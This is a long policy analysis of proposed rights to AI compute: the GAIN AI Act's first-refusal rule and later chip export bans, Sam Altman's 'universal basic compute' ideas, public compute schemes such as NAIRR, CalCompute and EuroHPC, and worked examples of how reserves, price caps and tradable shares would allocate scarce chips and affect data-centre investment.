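The law would therefore not have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before a Canadian startup. But a chipmaker could lose its licence only because of a backlog of American orders, so one that wanted to sell to China would have had a reason to fill American orders before Canadian ones.

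### From first refusal to a ban

The Senate passed its defence bill by 77 votes to 20 on 9 October 2025. The GAIN AI Act was part of a package of amendments that senators considered uncontroversial, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The vote was on the whole defence bill, so it is weak evidence of support for first refusal.

The White House opposed the measure. David Sacks, its AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it, and Akin reports that the administration feared it would conflict with recent deals to sell chips to China. Sacks thought the United States was better off if the rest of the world, including China, depended on American chips.

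The House's defence bill contained nothing similar. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported in December that the final bill would probably omit the act. According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the law the president signed on 18 December 2025 restricts American investment in Chinese technology but does not give American chip buyers first refusal.

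In 2026 Congress turned to stricter export controls. By July, three other bills were likely to be added to the Senate's next defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. These bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, would limit exports of chips and of the machines that make them. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks champions, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to countries of concern for at least 18 months. The House's bill included all three acts by 8 December, and Congress was expected to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security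 and Match Acts* (2026).

Unlike first refusal, a ban keeps chips out of China even if no American wants them, and the factory capacity it frees can serve buyers anywhere else. A Canadian startup would benefit on the same terms as an American one, and neither would have priority over other buyers. Congress therefore dropped the idea of a right to buy when it moved from first refusal to a ban.

### Whether American buyers were short of chips

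The September amendment opens with the premise that demand for advanced chips "far exceeds the supply" and that Americans wait many months for them. Its supporters relied heavily on a remark by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told investors in August 2025 that everything was sold out and that startups were scrambling for capacity. Transformer reports that Nvidia later said this was true of cloud rentals, not of chips. The policy analyst Paul Triolo argued that long waits are normal for advanced chips and do not prove a shortage.

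Nvidia's distinction does not help startups much, since they rent from cloud companies and cannot use chips that those companies have not bought or installed. But the distinction weakens the case for a law about chip sales. Cloud companies may be short of electricity rather than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) cites Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power, not chips. Amazon's chief executive said that power might be the bottleneck but that chips could become the bottleneck later.

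The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, went further in July 2025, saying there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The rental shortage of spring 2026 cast doubt on this, although some contract prices were falling by November. The supporters' premise was fairly accurate for much of 2026 but less so by the end of the year, at least for small clusters. A permanent law would need a test to distinguish these periods, which is the purpose of the backlog certificate.

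### Whether exports caused the shortage

Supporters also had to show that chips sold to China would otherwise have gone to Americans. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) told Transformer that every chip made for Nvidia since 2022 had more willing buyers than the company could supply. Any sale to China would therefore have left fewer chips for other customers. Nvidia replied that selling H20s did not affect its supply of other products. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund found this implausible because H20s contain the same components as Nvidia's other chips and come from the same factories.

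Both sides could be right about different chips. Nvidia wrote off billions of dollars of H20 stock in spring 2025 after the government restricted exports. Selling those finished chips to China would not have reduced the supply of Blackwells to American buyers, but making more H20s would have taken memory and factory time that could have been used to make chips for Americans. The November bill partly reflects this difference, because its criteria include whether an export would reduce production for American buyers in the following year.

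Even so, few chips were at stake compared with American supply. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the United States had around 72%. If every Chinese-owned chip had gone to the United States instead, American compute would have been about 7% larger. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world adds that much in under four weeks. Some of those chips were Chinese-made, so the gain would have been smaller. However, the calculation leaves out smuggled chips and those rented abroad. China would also probably have bought far more under looser export rules, in which case first refusal would have mattered more.

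### Who would be first in line

Warren argued that the bill would keep small businesses and startups from having to wait behind China's technology giants, but they could still have had to wait behind American ones. If American requests exceeded the supply of chips, the chipmaker would decide which to fill, because the November bill sets no order among them and would bar federal officials from choosing.

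Suppose Nvidia gives notice of 50,000 chips, a hyperscaler asks for all of them, and a university asks for 64. Nvidia could sell the university its 64 and the hyperscaler the rest, or sell them all to the hyperscaler. The university's unfilled order might later count as part of a backlog and block another export, but only if it was properly documented and overdue. Under the bill, Nvidia could therefore still put some American customers behind others. Chris MacKenzie of ARI told Transformer that AI companies avoided speaking about the bill because Nvidia could move them "to the back of the line".

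The deadlines would also favour large buyers. A hyperscaler has data centres ready for new chips, money to pay a deposit at once and staff to watch for notices. A public university often has to invite competing bids, which can take months. It might meet the deadline of 15 business days if regulators accepted a letter of intent as a material step, but probably not if they required payment. The September amendment would have been better for small buyers in one respect, because regulators would have had to let them combine their requests to match the whole amount on sale.

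A university might not have wanted the chips. The main Nvidia chip in dispute in 2025 was the H20, which does 16-bit arithmetic at about 15% of an H100's speed. The startup would have needed about 6,700 H20s to match 1,000 H100s for training, although the H20's fast memory makes it well suited to inference. First refusal would have been more useful in 2026, when the government allowed some sales to China of the H200, which is as fast as an H100 and has more memory.

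The most certain gain for hyperscalers in the November bill was an export-licence exemption. It would have let a "trusted" American company export chips to its own data centres in most countries without the licences that existing rules require. To qualify, the company would have needed strong security, annual audits or attestations, and at least half of its computing power in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill. A startup with no data centres abroad would have gained nothing from the exemption, and the exported chips would have been unavailable to American buyers who needed them at home.

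Giving domestic buyers first refusal could therefore have widened access for smaller trainers if cloud companies bought the extra chips and rented them out. It would have done less to create new frontier trainers, because the buyers best able to claim large lots of chips already own or supply the existing frontier trainers.

### The effect on chipmakers

Brookings argues that first refusal discourages other bidders. A Chinese company that spends months negotiating for 50,000 chips could lose them to an American buyer at the last moment, so it would offer less or turn to a Chinese supplier. Public notices would also show non-American chipmakers what their rivals were selling. That objection applies more to the September amendment, which requires the notice to include price and quantity, than to the November bill, which lets chipmakers withhold prices, contract terms and customers' names. Supporters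 would probably welcome fewer Chinese bids. If prices fell as a result, American buyers would gain in the short run, but chipmakers would have less to invest.

In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, trade lawyer Thomas Howell calls the bill protectionism because it would ration even chips weak enough for the government to allow their sale to China. Banks described it in similar terms, as "simply an American first amendment". Howell also expects paperwork to slow deliveries to both American and foreign buyers, and lost sales to reduce research spending.

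A chipmaker would lose little revenue if American buyers were waiting for every chip, because it could sell to them instead. If none were waiting, it could sign the certificates and export. So if Nvidia is right that the bill addresses "a problem that does not exist", complying should usually cost little. The main cost would come from uncertainty. A chipmaker would have to predict American demand a year ahead, and Brookings warns that regulators who later saw a shortage might decide it had been foreseeable. The bill would let them penalise misrepresentation, so a cautious company might give up exports that the law allowed.

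### Taking away the ability to rent

The GAIN AI Act would have left Chinese developers another way to use American chips. Americans would have had no first refusal on chips bought by a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent, even if that company rented them to a Chinese laboratory. A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets such rentals. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

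This rule reduces one group's access without giving anyone else a right to the compute. The roughly 300 megawatts it freed would power about 144,000 GB300s, but no university or startup had first refusal on those chips. A cloud company could rent them to small customers or rent them all to a frontier laboratory for five years.

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented compute in overseas data centres, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). That estimate comes from unnamed sources, and the rule may not cut off all access, since some data centres could get licences. But the estimate is consistent with the other evidence that a skilled developer can stay close to the frontier with rented chips.

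Americans could lose access too, because Moonshot releases its models' weights. If no better open-weight model appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap of 64 days at release would grow to about 250 days after six months and 430 after a year. A university that runs Kimi on its own chips might have to use an older model for longer, even though the rule made more chips available to rent.

### Nationality and access to models

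In June 2026 the US government applied a nationality rule to finished models. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national used Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The government cited a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, and said the order effectively forced it to switch off both models for all customers worldwide to be sure of complying. Both models were still offline two weeks later.

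A chipmaker selling thousands of chips can check who the buyer is and where its parent company is based, but a developer would have to establish the nationality of every user, including foreign employees of American companies. In this case, a restriction on foreigners also cut off American users of frontier AI.

The GAIN AI bills do not define "United States person", but the 2018 act they would amend defines the term to include any company organised under American law. So a foreign company's American subsidiary would apparently have had first refusal, while a Canadian startup with no American subsidiary would not.

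## A guaranteed share of compute

A right to a share would give people some compute whether or not they could afford it, whereas a right of first refusal would help only buyers who can pay for the chips. The idea's best-known advocate is Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whose proposals have changed considerably since 2024. Several governments already give researchers free or cheap compute, but as grants that they have to apply for.

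### What Altman has proposed

In the Stanford eCorner interview *Global and Equitable AI Access* (2024), Altman predicted that people would come to see it as "a human right to get access to a certain amount of compute". He wanted fair access for training as well as inference. He did not say how much compute the right would cover or who would have to provide it.

In May 2024, Sam Altman described a similar idea on the *All-In* podcast, calling it "universal basic compute". According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, everyone would get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a model that did not yet exist, which they could use, resell or donate to cancer research. This sounds more like a right to run OpenAI's model than a right to train another one.

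Altman's February 2025 essay *Three Observations* mentions a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, but suggests that making AI as cheap as possible might achieve the same thing, since the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year. Lower prices would help people who are content with last year's abilities, but the price of the newest model can still rise, as it did when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra.

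By April 2026 Altman had lost some of his faith in universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, and preferred "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else", as quoted in Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*. He said a fixed payment would not give people a shared interest in AI's gains as income shifts from workers to owners, as quoted in AI Digest's *Sam Altman No Longer Believes In Universal Basic Income*. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* describes the Public Wealth Fund that OpenAI proposed the same month, through which all citizens would own part of the AI economy even if they had no investments of their own.

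OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls these ideas "early and exploratory". OpenAI offers up to $1 million in credits to researchers who develop them, but the credits pay for using its models, not for chips to train new ones. A stake in a wealth fund would not give anyone chips either. Only the first of Altman's four versions clearly includes compute for training.

### A share to use and a share to sell

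If the world's compute at the end of 2026 were divided equally, each person would get about 55 GPU-hours a year, worth roughly $150. If the law let people use their share but not sell it, only those with a use for GPU-hours would benefit. Someone who wanted to fine-tune a small model, for example, would save about $150.

If people could sell their shares, each share would be worth close to $150 in cash. Weeks's objection that nobody can pay rent with compute applies only to shares that people cannot sell. TechSpot doubts that many people would welcome compute in place of a monthly payment, but if they could sell it, they would lose little beyond a broker's fee and some trouble.

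A share that people can sell still differs from cash because its value follows the price of compute. At the one-year H100 rental price, 55 GPU-hours were worth $94 in October 2025 and $129 in March 2026. Someone who received $94 in cash in October could buy only 40 hours with it in March. When rental prices fall, the person with cash can buy more hours than the share provides.

The law could promise each person an equal, fixed fraction of the world's compute instead of a fixed number of hours. That fraction was worth about $50 at the end of 2025, and its value would have tripled in a year. This kind of guarantee comes closest to the shared interest Altman wants, but a public fund that bought stock in AI companies could provide something similar without giving anyone GPU-hours.

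Granting compute also has an advantage over granting cash when providers have no chips left to rent. Many providers were fully booked in spring 2026, so a university with a cash grant could not have rented chips from them, but a public scheme with its own chips could have supplied some.

Providing goods instead of money can also lower prices. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran showed this in 2019 with data from a Mexican programme that randomly assigned villages to receive boxes of food, cash of equal value, or nothing. Food prices fell by about 4% in villages that received boxes and barely changed in those that received cash, because the boxes brought in extra food. Free compute would lower prices only if the government added chips to the world's supply instead of giving people time on existing ones.

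A ban on resale would stop large developers from buying up everyone's shares, but many shares would go unused.

Weeks's stronger objection is that the companies behind these proposals would control the benefit. OpenAI could change the terms of a share it gave out voluntarily. Weeks prefers taxes and a public fund like Norway's, which holds about $2 trillion under a mandate set by parliament. In Hohfeld's terms, people would have a claim to a share only if a statute or contract obliged someone to provide it.

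### Public compute schemes

The existing schemes closest to a guaranteed share of compute are small compared with the compute a frontier developer uses. The table compares them with the 1.74 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute has probably grown a great deal since then. For the EU and the UK, the table counts only the largest machine.

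| Scheme | Compute | Share of OpenAI's | Who can apply | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | About 5,000 H100s (2025 estimate) | 0.3% | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits, some small businesses | Free |
| California's CalCompute | None yet | 0% | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU's EuroHPC (Jupiter) | About 24,000 H100-class chips | 1.4% | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Free for published research; commercial users pay |
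| UK AI Research Resource (Isambard-AI) | About 5,400 H100-class chips | 0.3% | Researchers, some smaller companies | Free |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000 GPUs of several types (2025) | About 2%, if each equals an H100 | Researchers, students, startups, public bodies | About 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour on average |

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves estimated its capacity at 5,000 H100s and judged that too little for the country's researchers (*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, 2025). NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later (Kelley, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, 2026).

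The pilot had served more than 400 research teams by autumn 2025, according to CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*. A year later, Jamison (2026) reported more than 800 projects in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. The first figure counts teams and the second counts projects, and one team can run several projects, so the two figures do not show that the programme doubled in size. Neither includes applicants the pilot refused.

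In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) made NAIRR permanent by setting up an operations centre. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with a centre in Texas, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). The award of up to $35 million over five years pays for management, not new chips, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Even if the centre could spend it all on renting chips, $7 million a year would get about 290 H100s at the October 2026 price. The NSF is separately offering $100 million for state and regional compute hubs.

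Running all year, 5,000 H100s provide about 44 million GPU-hours. If NAIRR gave every hour to one developer, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 19 months, and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take 15 years. If it divided the hours equally among 800 projects, each would get about 55,000 GPU-hours a year, worth $150,000. That is almost enough to train a small model from scratch, so NAIRR can support many smaller trainers but not a frontier one.

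CalCompute has not been built. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law that created it in September 2025, but the scheme takes effect only if the legislature funds it, according to the advocacy site California Compute. In March 2026 the site listed the funding as pending, and the state had not yet appointed the 14-member consortium that is meant to plan the scheme. The statute, as reproduced on Counsel Stack, requires the consortium to report by 1 January 2027 on costs, funding, governance and rules for use. The state's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report in August 2026. One group has asked for private donations to write the report, in Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*.

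CalCompute was also part of SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 after OpenAI lobbied against it. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* contrasts that lobbying with OpenAI's later calls for broader access to AI. The article also discusses a more sympathetic explanation, that OpenAI mainly objected to states regulating AI.

The EU shares supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021–2027. Researchers can use the machines for free, as can companies that publish their results. In 2025 the EU planned to have 15 "AI Factories", supercomputing centres that also support startups, by the end of 2026. Nagar and Eaves expected the factories' nine new supercomputers to triple EuroHPC's AI capacity.

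Jupiter, in Germany, could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, but only if EuroHPC gave the whole machine to one project. The Commission has also proposed "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each. If those chips matched H100s, one site could do the same run in a month. But private investors are supposed to pay for most of each gigafactory, so they will probably want to sell much of the compute.

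In 2025 Britain's government promised to expand its AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, or about 1.8-fold a year. If the world's stock of compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the resource will have a smaller share of it in 2030 than in 2025.

India subsidises chips that private companies own. In 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a national language model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. Those 18 million GPU-hours are enough for 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. India could create a serious model developer by concentrating its support on one company, using fewer chips than NAIRR spreads over hundreds of projects. But the hundreds of Indian researchers who might have shared those chips had to find compute elsewhere for six months.

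### Why these schemes are grants

American law distinguishes between benefits people are entitled to and benefits they hope for. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Court explained that this kind of protection requires a "legitimate claim of entitlement", and that needing or wanting a benefit is not enough.

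Everyone who meets the conditions for welfare is entitled to it, but NAIRR applicants compete for limited compute, so a good project can lose to a better one. A refused applicant who showed that officials broke their own rules would normally win only a new review of the proposal.

Governments can also let a whole scheme lapse. If NAIRR had expired in January 2026, future applicants would have had no claim to a replacement. California's legislature can prevent CalCompute from starting by not funding it.

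### What an entitlement would need

To turn a grant into a right, a law would have to specify who has the right and how much compute each holder gets. It would also need a rule for choosing among claims when there is not enough compute for everyone, and a way for people who are wrongly refused to appeal.

Suppose Congress entitled every university AI laboratory to 10,000 GPU-hours a year, worth about $27,000. NAIRR could supply at most 4,380 laboratories. If twice as many qualified, Congress would have to double NAIRR's compute, halve each laboratory's entitlement or decide which laboratories had the stronger claims. It could avoid the shortfall by promising each laboratory an equal share of NAIRR's compute, but then no laboratory could count on getting a useful amount.

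*Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (Lane, Mittal and Torres-Knoop, 2026) describes a way to make these choices, drawn from a project to allocate time on a Dutch quantum computer. Quantum computers cannot train today's frontier models, but public ones are scarce too. Under this method, the organisation that runs a machine first works out which decisions the law leaves to it. It then lists its values, identifies where they conflict, and discusses the conflicts with users and other affected people before writing its access policy. If some conflicts remain, it reconsiders its values and tries again.

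Lane and colleagues start from the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Three laboratories with claims of strength 3, 2 and 1 could divide 600,000 GPU-hours into 300,000, 200,000 and 100,000. If each needed all 600,000 to train its model, dividing them would help nobody. Broome accepts lotteries for goods that people cannot usefully divide, so the laboratories could instead have chances of one half, one third and one sixth of receiving all the hours. Someone would still have to decide how strong each claim is.

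Half of the Dutch machine's time belongs to EuroHPC. By law, EuroHPC must give this time free to researchers who publish openly, but it can sell up to 20% of its half to commercial users, who don't have to wait for peer review. A consortium of Dutch, Belgian and French institutions decides how to use the other half.

Lane and colleagues tested their method at a workshop in February 2025 with researchers, Dutch officials and staff from SURF, the research cooperative that was to host the machine. Choosing projects on scientific merit alone favours people who already have experience and resources, so participants suggested teaching newcomers first and giving merit more weight later. They also suggested keeping the newest equipment for the best research and opening older equipment to the public.

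Older chips could still provide a lot of computing power for AI. The 50,000 or so H200s that Anthropic was reportedly giving up in late 2026 have about ten times NAIRR's estimated computing power. But a government that wanted them would have to outbid other customers. Renting that many chips at the October 2026 price for H100s would cost $1.2 billion a year.

Workshop participants were also willing to let some users pay, mostly on condition that the money improved the quantum computer for users who could not pay. Others wanted SURF and its partners to earn as much as possible while quantum computers were scarce. Participants also worried about enforcement, because an applicant could describe a commercial product as research. A free allocation of GPU-hours would give applicants the same reason to mislabel their work.

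The framework is more useful for choosing among applicants than for giving them rights. The people consulted can only advise, because the organisation that runs the machine makes the final decision. Lane and colleagues leave open what recourse a refused applicant should have.

Elinor Ostrom's research suggests an answer. She studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed successfully for generations. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses eight principles from her research to classify schemes for sharing AI resources. One principle is that users need a quick, cheap way to settle disputes. Another is that most people affected by the rules should be able to help change them, which goes further than the Dutch workshop did.

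For compute, this could mean an independent panel that rules within weeks and can order the scheme to provide the GPU-hours. If officials had wrongly classed a laboratory as commercial, it would then get its 10,000 GPU-hours, not just a second review.

The comparison with fisheries and irrigation has limits because Ostrom's communities often maintained the resource themselves, whereas a university that receives free compute does nothing to maintain the chips. Ostrom's principles also link what people take to what they contribute. EuroHPC's requirement to publish results is one way to make users give something back.

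### Whether free compute changes what researchers produce

NSF says NAIRR has enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". Counting projects cannot confirm this, because some teams might have found compute elsewhere. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won compute with those who narrowly missed it, since the two groups should be similar in other ways.

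Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method in 2011 to study research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many rejected scientists found other funding. Similarly, free compute might add little for a team that needs eight GPUs and can rent them, but it should matter more for a team that needs a thousand.

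The evidence on computing itself is weaker. In 2015 Amy Apon and colleagues compared American universities with and without their own supercomputers. Those with supercomputers did research more efficiently in chemistry, physics and civil engineering, but not in computer science or economics. The supercomputers may not have caused the difference, since universities that buy them may differ in other ways. The study also predates large language models, which have greatly increased computer scientists' need for chips.

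BigScience, an international group of volunteer researchers, almost certainly could not have trained its BLOOM model without public compute. The group used about a million GPU-hours on a French public supercomputer and had no comparable cluster of its own. It released BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022, two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model of about the same size. A large grant of compute can therefore enable a new group to train a large model, though this example does not establish how much useful research followed.

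### The argument from freedom of science

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint. Marciniak bases the case for independent research capacity at universities partly on this article. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 1973, holding that the state must support free science with staff, money and organisation.

The argument supports a minimum amount of compute, enough for universities to test companies' claims, identify risks and develop alternatives. Marciniak explicitly rejects a general right to unlimited compute. The Charter does not set university budgets. It binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but not private cloud companies, so a researcher who could not get chips would have to bring any complaint against a public body.

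The amount of compute researchers need depends on what they want to check. A compressed copy of Kimi K3 needs about 18 H100s, so 5,000 H100s could run a copy for each of 277 universities. By that standard, a scheme of NAIRR's size is close to adequate for studying open-weight models. But repeating GPT-6 Astra's training run would take all of the scheme's chips for 15 years, and a university couldn't inspect a closed model however many chips it had.

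Marciniak warns that free cloud credits can steer researchers toward topics that suit the provider's platform and leave them dependent on the companies they are supposed to scrutinize. Some of NAIRR's compute comes from such donations. A university testing a Microsoft product would be more independent if it used a government supercomputer instead of credits from Microsoft.

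## Sharing scarce compute and paying for more of it

When every chip is already sold or rented, any compute that a law directs to one developer has to come from another. An invented example with a fixed supply shows who gains and loses under each kind of right. Over several years, the same laws can also change how much compute companies build.

### One hundred units of compute

Suppose developers have 100 units of compute to share for a year, and each unit is 200 H100s in a connected cluster. Two rich developers want 45 units each. A frontier run takes 40 units, since 8,000 H100s running for a year yield about 10^26 FLOP. Ten small developers want 5 units each, the same 1,000 H100s as the startup in earlier sections, but can do useful work with less. Together the twelve developers want 140 units.

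| Rule | Units for the two rich developers | Frontier runs | Small developers with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the highest bidder, or equal terms at the market price | 45 and 45 | 2 | 2 in full |
| Proportional cuts | 32 and 32 | 0 | 10, with 3.6 units each |
| 20 units reserved for small developers | 40 and 40 | 2 | 4 in full |
| 30 units reserved for small developers | 45 and 25 | 1 | 6 in full |
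| Domestic priority, with one rich developer abroad | 45 and 5 | 1 | 10 in full, if all are domestic |
| Equal shares that holders can sell | 45 and 45 | 2 | 2 in full; the others get money |

The table has no row for freedom from restriction because it does not change how sellers divide the chips they have. A right to be served at the market price does not change the outcome here either. Eight small developers get nothing even though the seller offered them the same price as everyone else.

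Proportional cuts give each developer 71% of its request. Every small developer gets some compute, but neither rich developer can complete a frontier run within the year.

The 20-unit reserve leaves 80 units, which is enough for two frontier runs only if the rich developers split them evenly. If one takes its full 45, the other has 35 and needs to buy five more. A 30-unit reserve leaves enough for one frontier run at most, and an even split of 35 each would allow none. The developer that falls short might give up and release its units, and then all ten small developers could have their five units each.

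The result of domestic priority depends on which developers are foreign. If both rich developers are domestic and all the small ones are foreign, the result is the same as under bidding. If one rich developer and five small ones are foreign, they compete for the 30 units left over, and the small ones probably lose. The GAIN AI Act would have applied this kind of priority only against buyers from certain countries.

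Equal shares would give each of the twelve developers 8.3 units. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, a unit costs $4.8 million for the year. The rich developers would each buy about 37 more units, paying the small developers a total of $352 million. Eight of the small developers would sell their entire share and receive $40 million each.

### What drives these results

The two reserves differ by only ten units, but the larger one fully supplies two more small developers and allows one fewer frontier run. A rule can therefore widen access for smaller trainers while narrowing it for frontier trainers, and a modest change in the rule can determine whether it does both.

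That conclusion depends heavily on treating 40 units as a hard minimum. A developer with 32 units could keep its chips for 15 months and finish the same run about three months late. Proportional cuts would then delay two frontier runs without preventing them. The delay still matters because the largest runs elsewhere would grow by more than 40% in those three months at the recent rate of 4.3-fold a year.

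The example also assumes that the rich developers outbid the small ones for every unit they want. The first 40 units are worth a lot to a rich developer because it cannot complete a frontier run without them, but the last five may be worth much less. If two more small developers could outbid the rich ones for those last units, ordinary bidding would produce two frontier runs and four fully supplied small developers, the same outcome as with the 20-unit reserve.

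The analysis of equal shares depends on the assumption that receiving $40 million of compute does not change what a small developer wants to do. But some small developers probably lose the bidding because they lack cash, even though they have a good use for the chips. If all ten small developers kept the 5 units they wanted and sold only the spare 3.3, the rich developers would have 50 units between them, enough for one frontier run. Tradable shares would therefore be closest to ordinary bidding when small developers already have good access to loans and investors.

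### Price caps and resale

A price cap makes compute cheaper for those who get it, but something other than price then has to determine who they are. Suppose the law caps rents at $1.52 per GPU-hour, the regulated price from the earlier example of a chip that lasts five years. If sellers then choose the customers with the longest contracts, the two rich developers still get 90 units and save $192 million a year, while the eight small developers still get nothing.

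A lottery would change that. Suppose the seller draws names at random and fills each request in full while units last. The first rich developer drawn always gets its 45 units. The second gets enough for a frontier run only if it is drawn before the fourth small developer, which happens 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, only one developer can do a frontier run, and all ten small developers get their full 5 units if the second rich developer declines a partial allotment.

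The result would not last if lottery winners could resell their compute. A small developer that rented 1,000 H100s at $1.52 an hour each and sublet them at $2.74 would make $10.7 million a year without training anything. The chips would end up roughly where bidding would have put them, and the cap would have moved money from the seller to the lottery winners.

A ban on resale would keep the chips with the winners, but it would be hard to enforce. SemiAnalysis heard in spring 2026 of customers subletting parts of the clusters they rented. A ban would also stop useful trades. Under proportional cuts, for example, one rich developer could buy 8 units from the other and complete a frontier run. Even direct rivals make such deals. SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and the price of that and part of Colossus 2 could exceed what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, according to Epoch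 AI.

### Why supply cannot grow at once

High rents for compute encourage companies to build more of it, but the parts take time to make. An AI server needs very fast memory beside each processor, as well as ordinary memory and storage. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for two common types of memory were on track to be four to five times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some operators then postponed or abandoned new clusters.

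The processors were also scarce, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had little spare capacity on one of its most advanced production lines. After making a processor, TSMC mounts it and its memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. In 2023 this step limited the supply of Nvidia's AI chips more than processor production did. New packaging lines and memory factories take years to plan and build, as do many large grid connections.

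Installation has become a smaller problem. In May 2025, CoreWeave took about three months to bring delivered hardware into service, but by late that year it took only weeks, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for AI output, counted in tokens, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce it was growing three- to fourfold. SemiAnalysis argues that customers who earn back several times what they spend on AI will accept much higher rents before they cut their use. If so, rising rents in a shortage price out customers with little money before additional chips arrive.

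### How long contracts pay for construction

A builder has to pay for chips before it earns anything from them. A neocloud that wants a cluster of 1,000 H100s, for example, would need $40 million at the earlier assumption of $40,000 per chip, which includes the chip's share of the building and network. If it puts in $8 million and borrows $32 million at 9% over five years, it will owe its lender $8.2 million a year and spend another $2 million a year running the cluster.

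With a five-year contract at $2.00 per GPU-hour, the neocloud earns $17.5 million a year. After running costs, it has almost twice what it needs for its loan payments. If rents fell to $1.00 and it had no contract, it would have $6.8 million left after running costs and could not make those payments, even with every chip rented. A cautious lender would therefore lend less to a neocloud without a contract, or charge it more interest.

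Suppose a law reserves 200 of the chips for customers on short rentals. If the lender counts only contracted income and wants the same margin of safety, it will lend about $25 million. The neocloud must then put in $15 million of its own money instead of $8 million. A reserve can therefore hinder construction even if small customers pay the full market price and rent every reserved chip.

A government could take on that risk. If it guaranteed $2.00 an hour on the 200 reserved chips, the lender could treat them as contracted, and the neocloud could borrow the full $32 million. If all 200 were rented, the guarantee would cost the government $1.75 million in a year when rents fell to $1.00 an hour and nothing in a year when they stayed above $2.00. Hyperscalers already do something similar when they contract for a neocloud's compute and resell it to an AI laboratory.

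### Why forced sharing can reduce building

Demand for a new data centre is uncertain when construction starts. Suppose the centre costs $100 million and will earn $160 million over its life if demand is strong but $60 million if demand is weak. If the two are equally likely, the builder expects to earn $110 million and goes ahead.

Then a law requires the builder to rent to anyone at cost, for a total of $100 million. When demand is strong, customers insist on the regulated price. When it is weak, they pay the lower market price. The builder can now expect only $80 million, so it does not build. To break even, it would need a regulated price that brought in $140 million when demand is strong. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) reviews this argument for telephone networks, where the owner takes the risk and its competitors can wait to see whether the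 investment succeeds.

The argument applies fully to price caps set at cost. It is much weaker against a duty to serve everyone at the market price, because the builder still earns $160 million when demand is strong. Such a duty could reduce building in other ways, for example if it barred the seller from giving a discount to the customer whose long contract secures the loan. It might also lead some companies to stop renting out chips, because a company that owes equal treatment only when it rents them out can avoid the duty by using all of them itself, as Meta does.

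### Holding back supply and shutting out rivals

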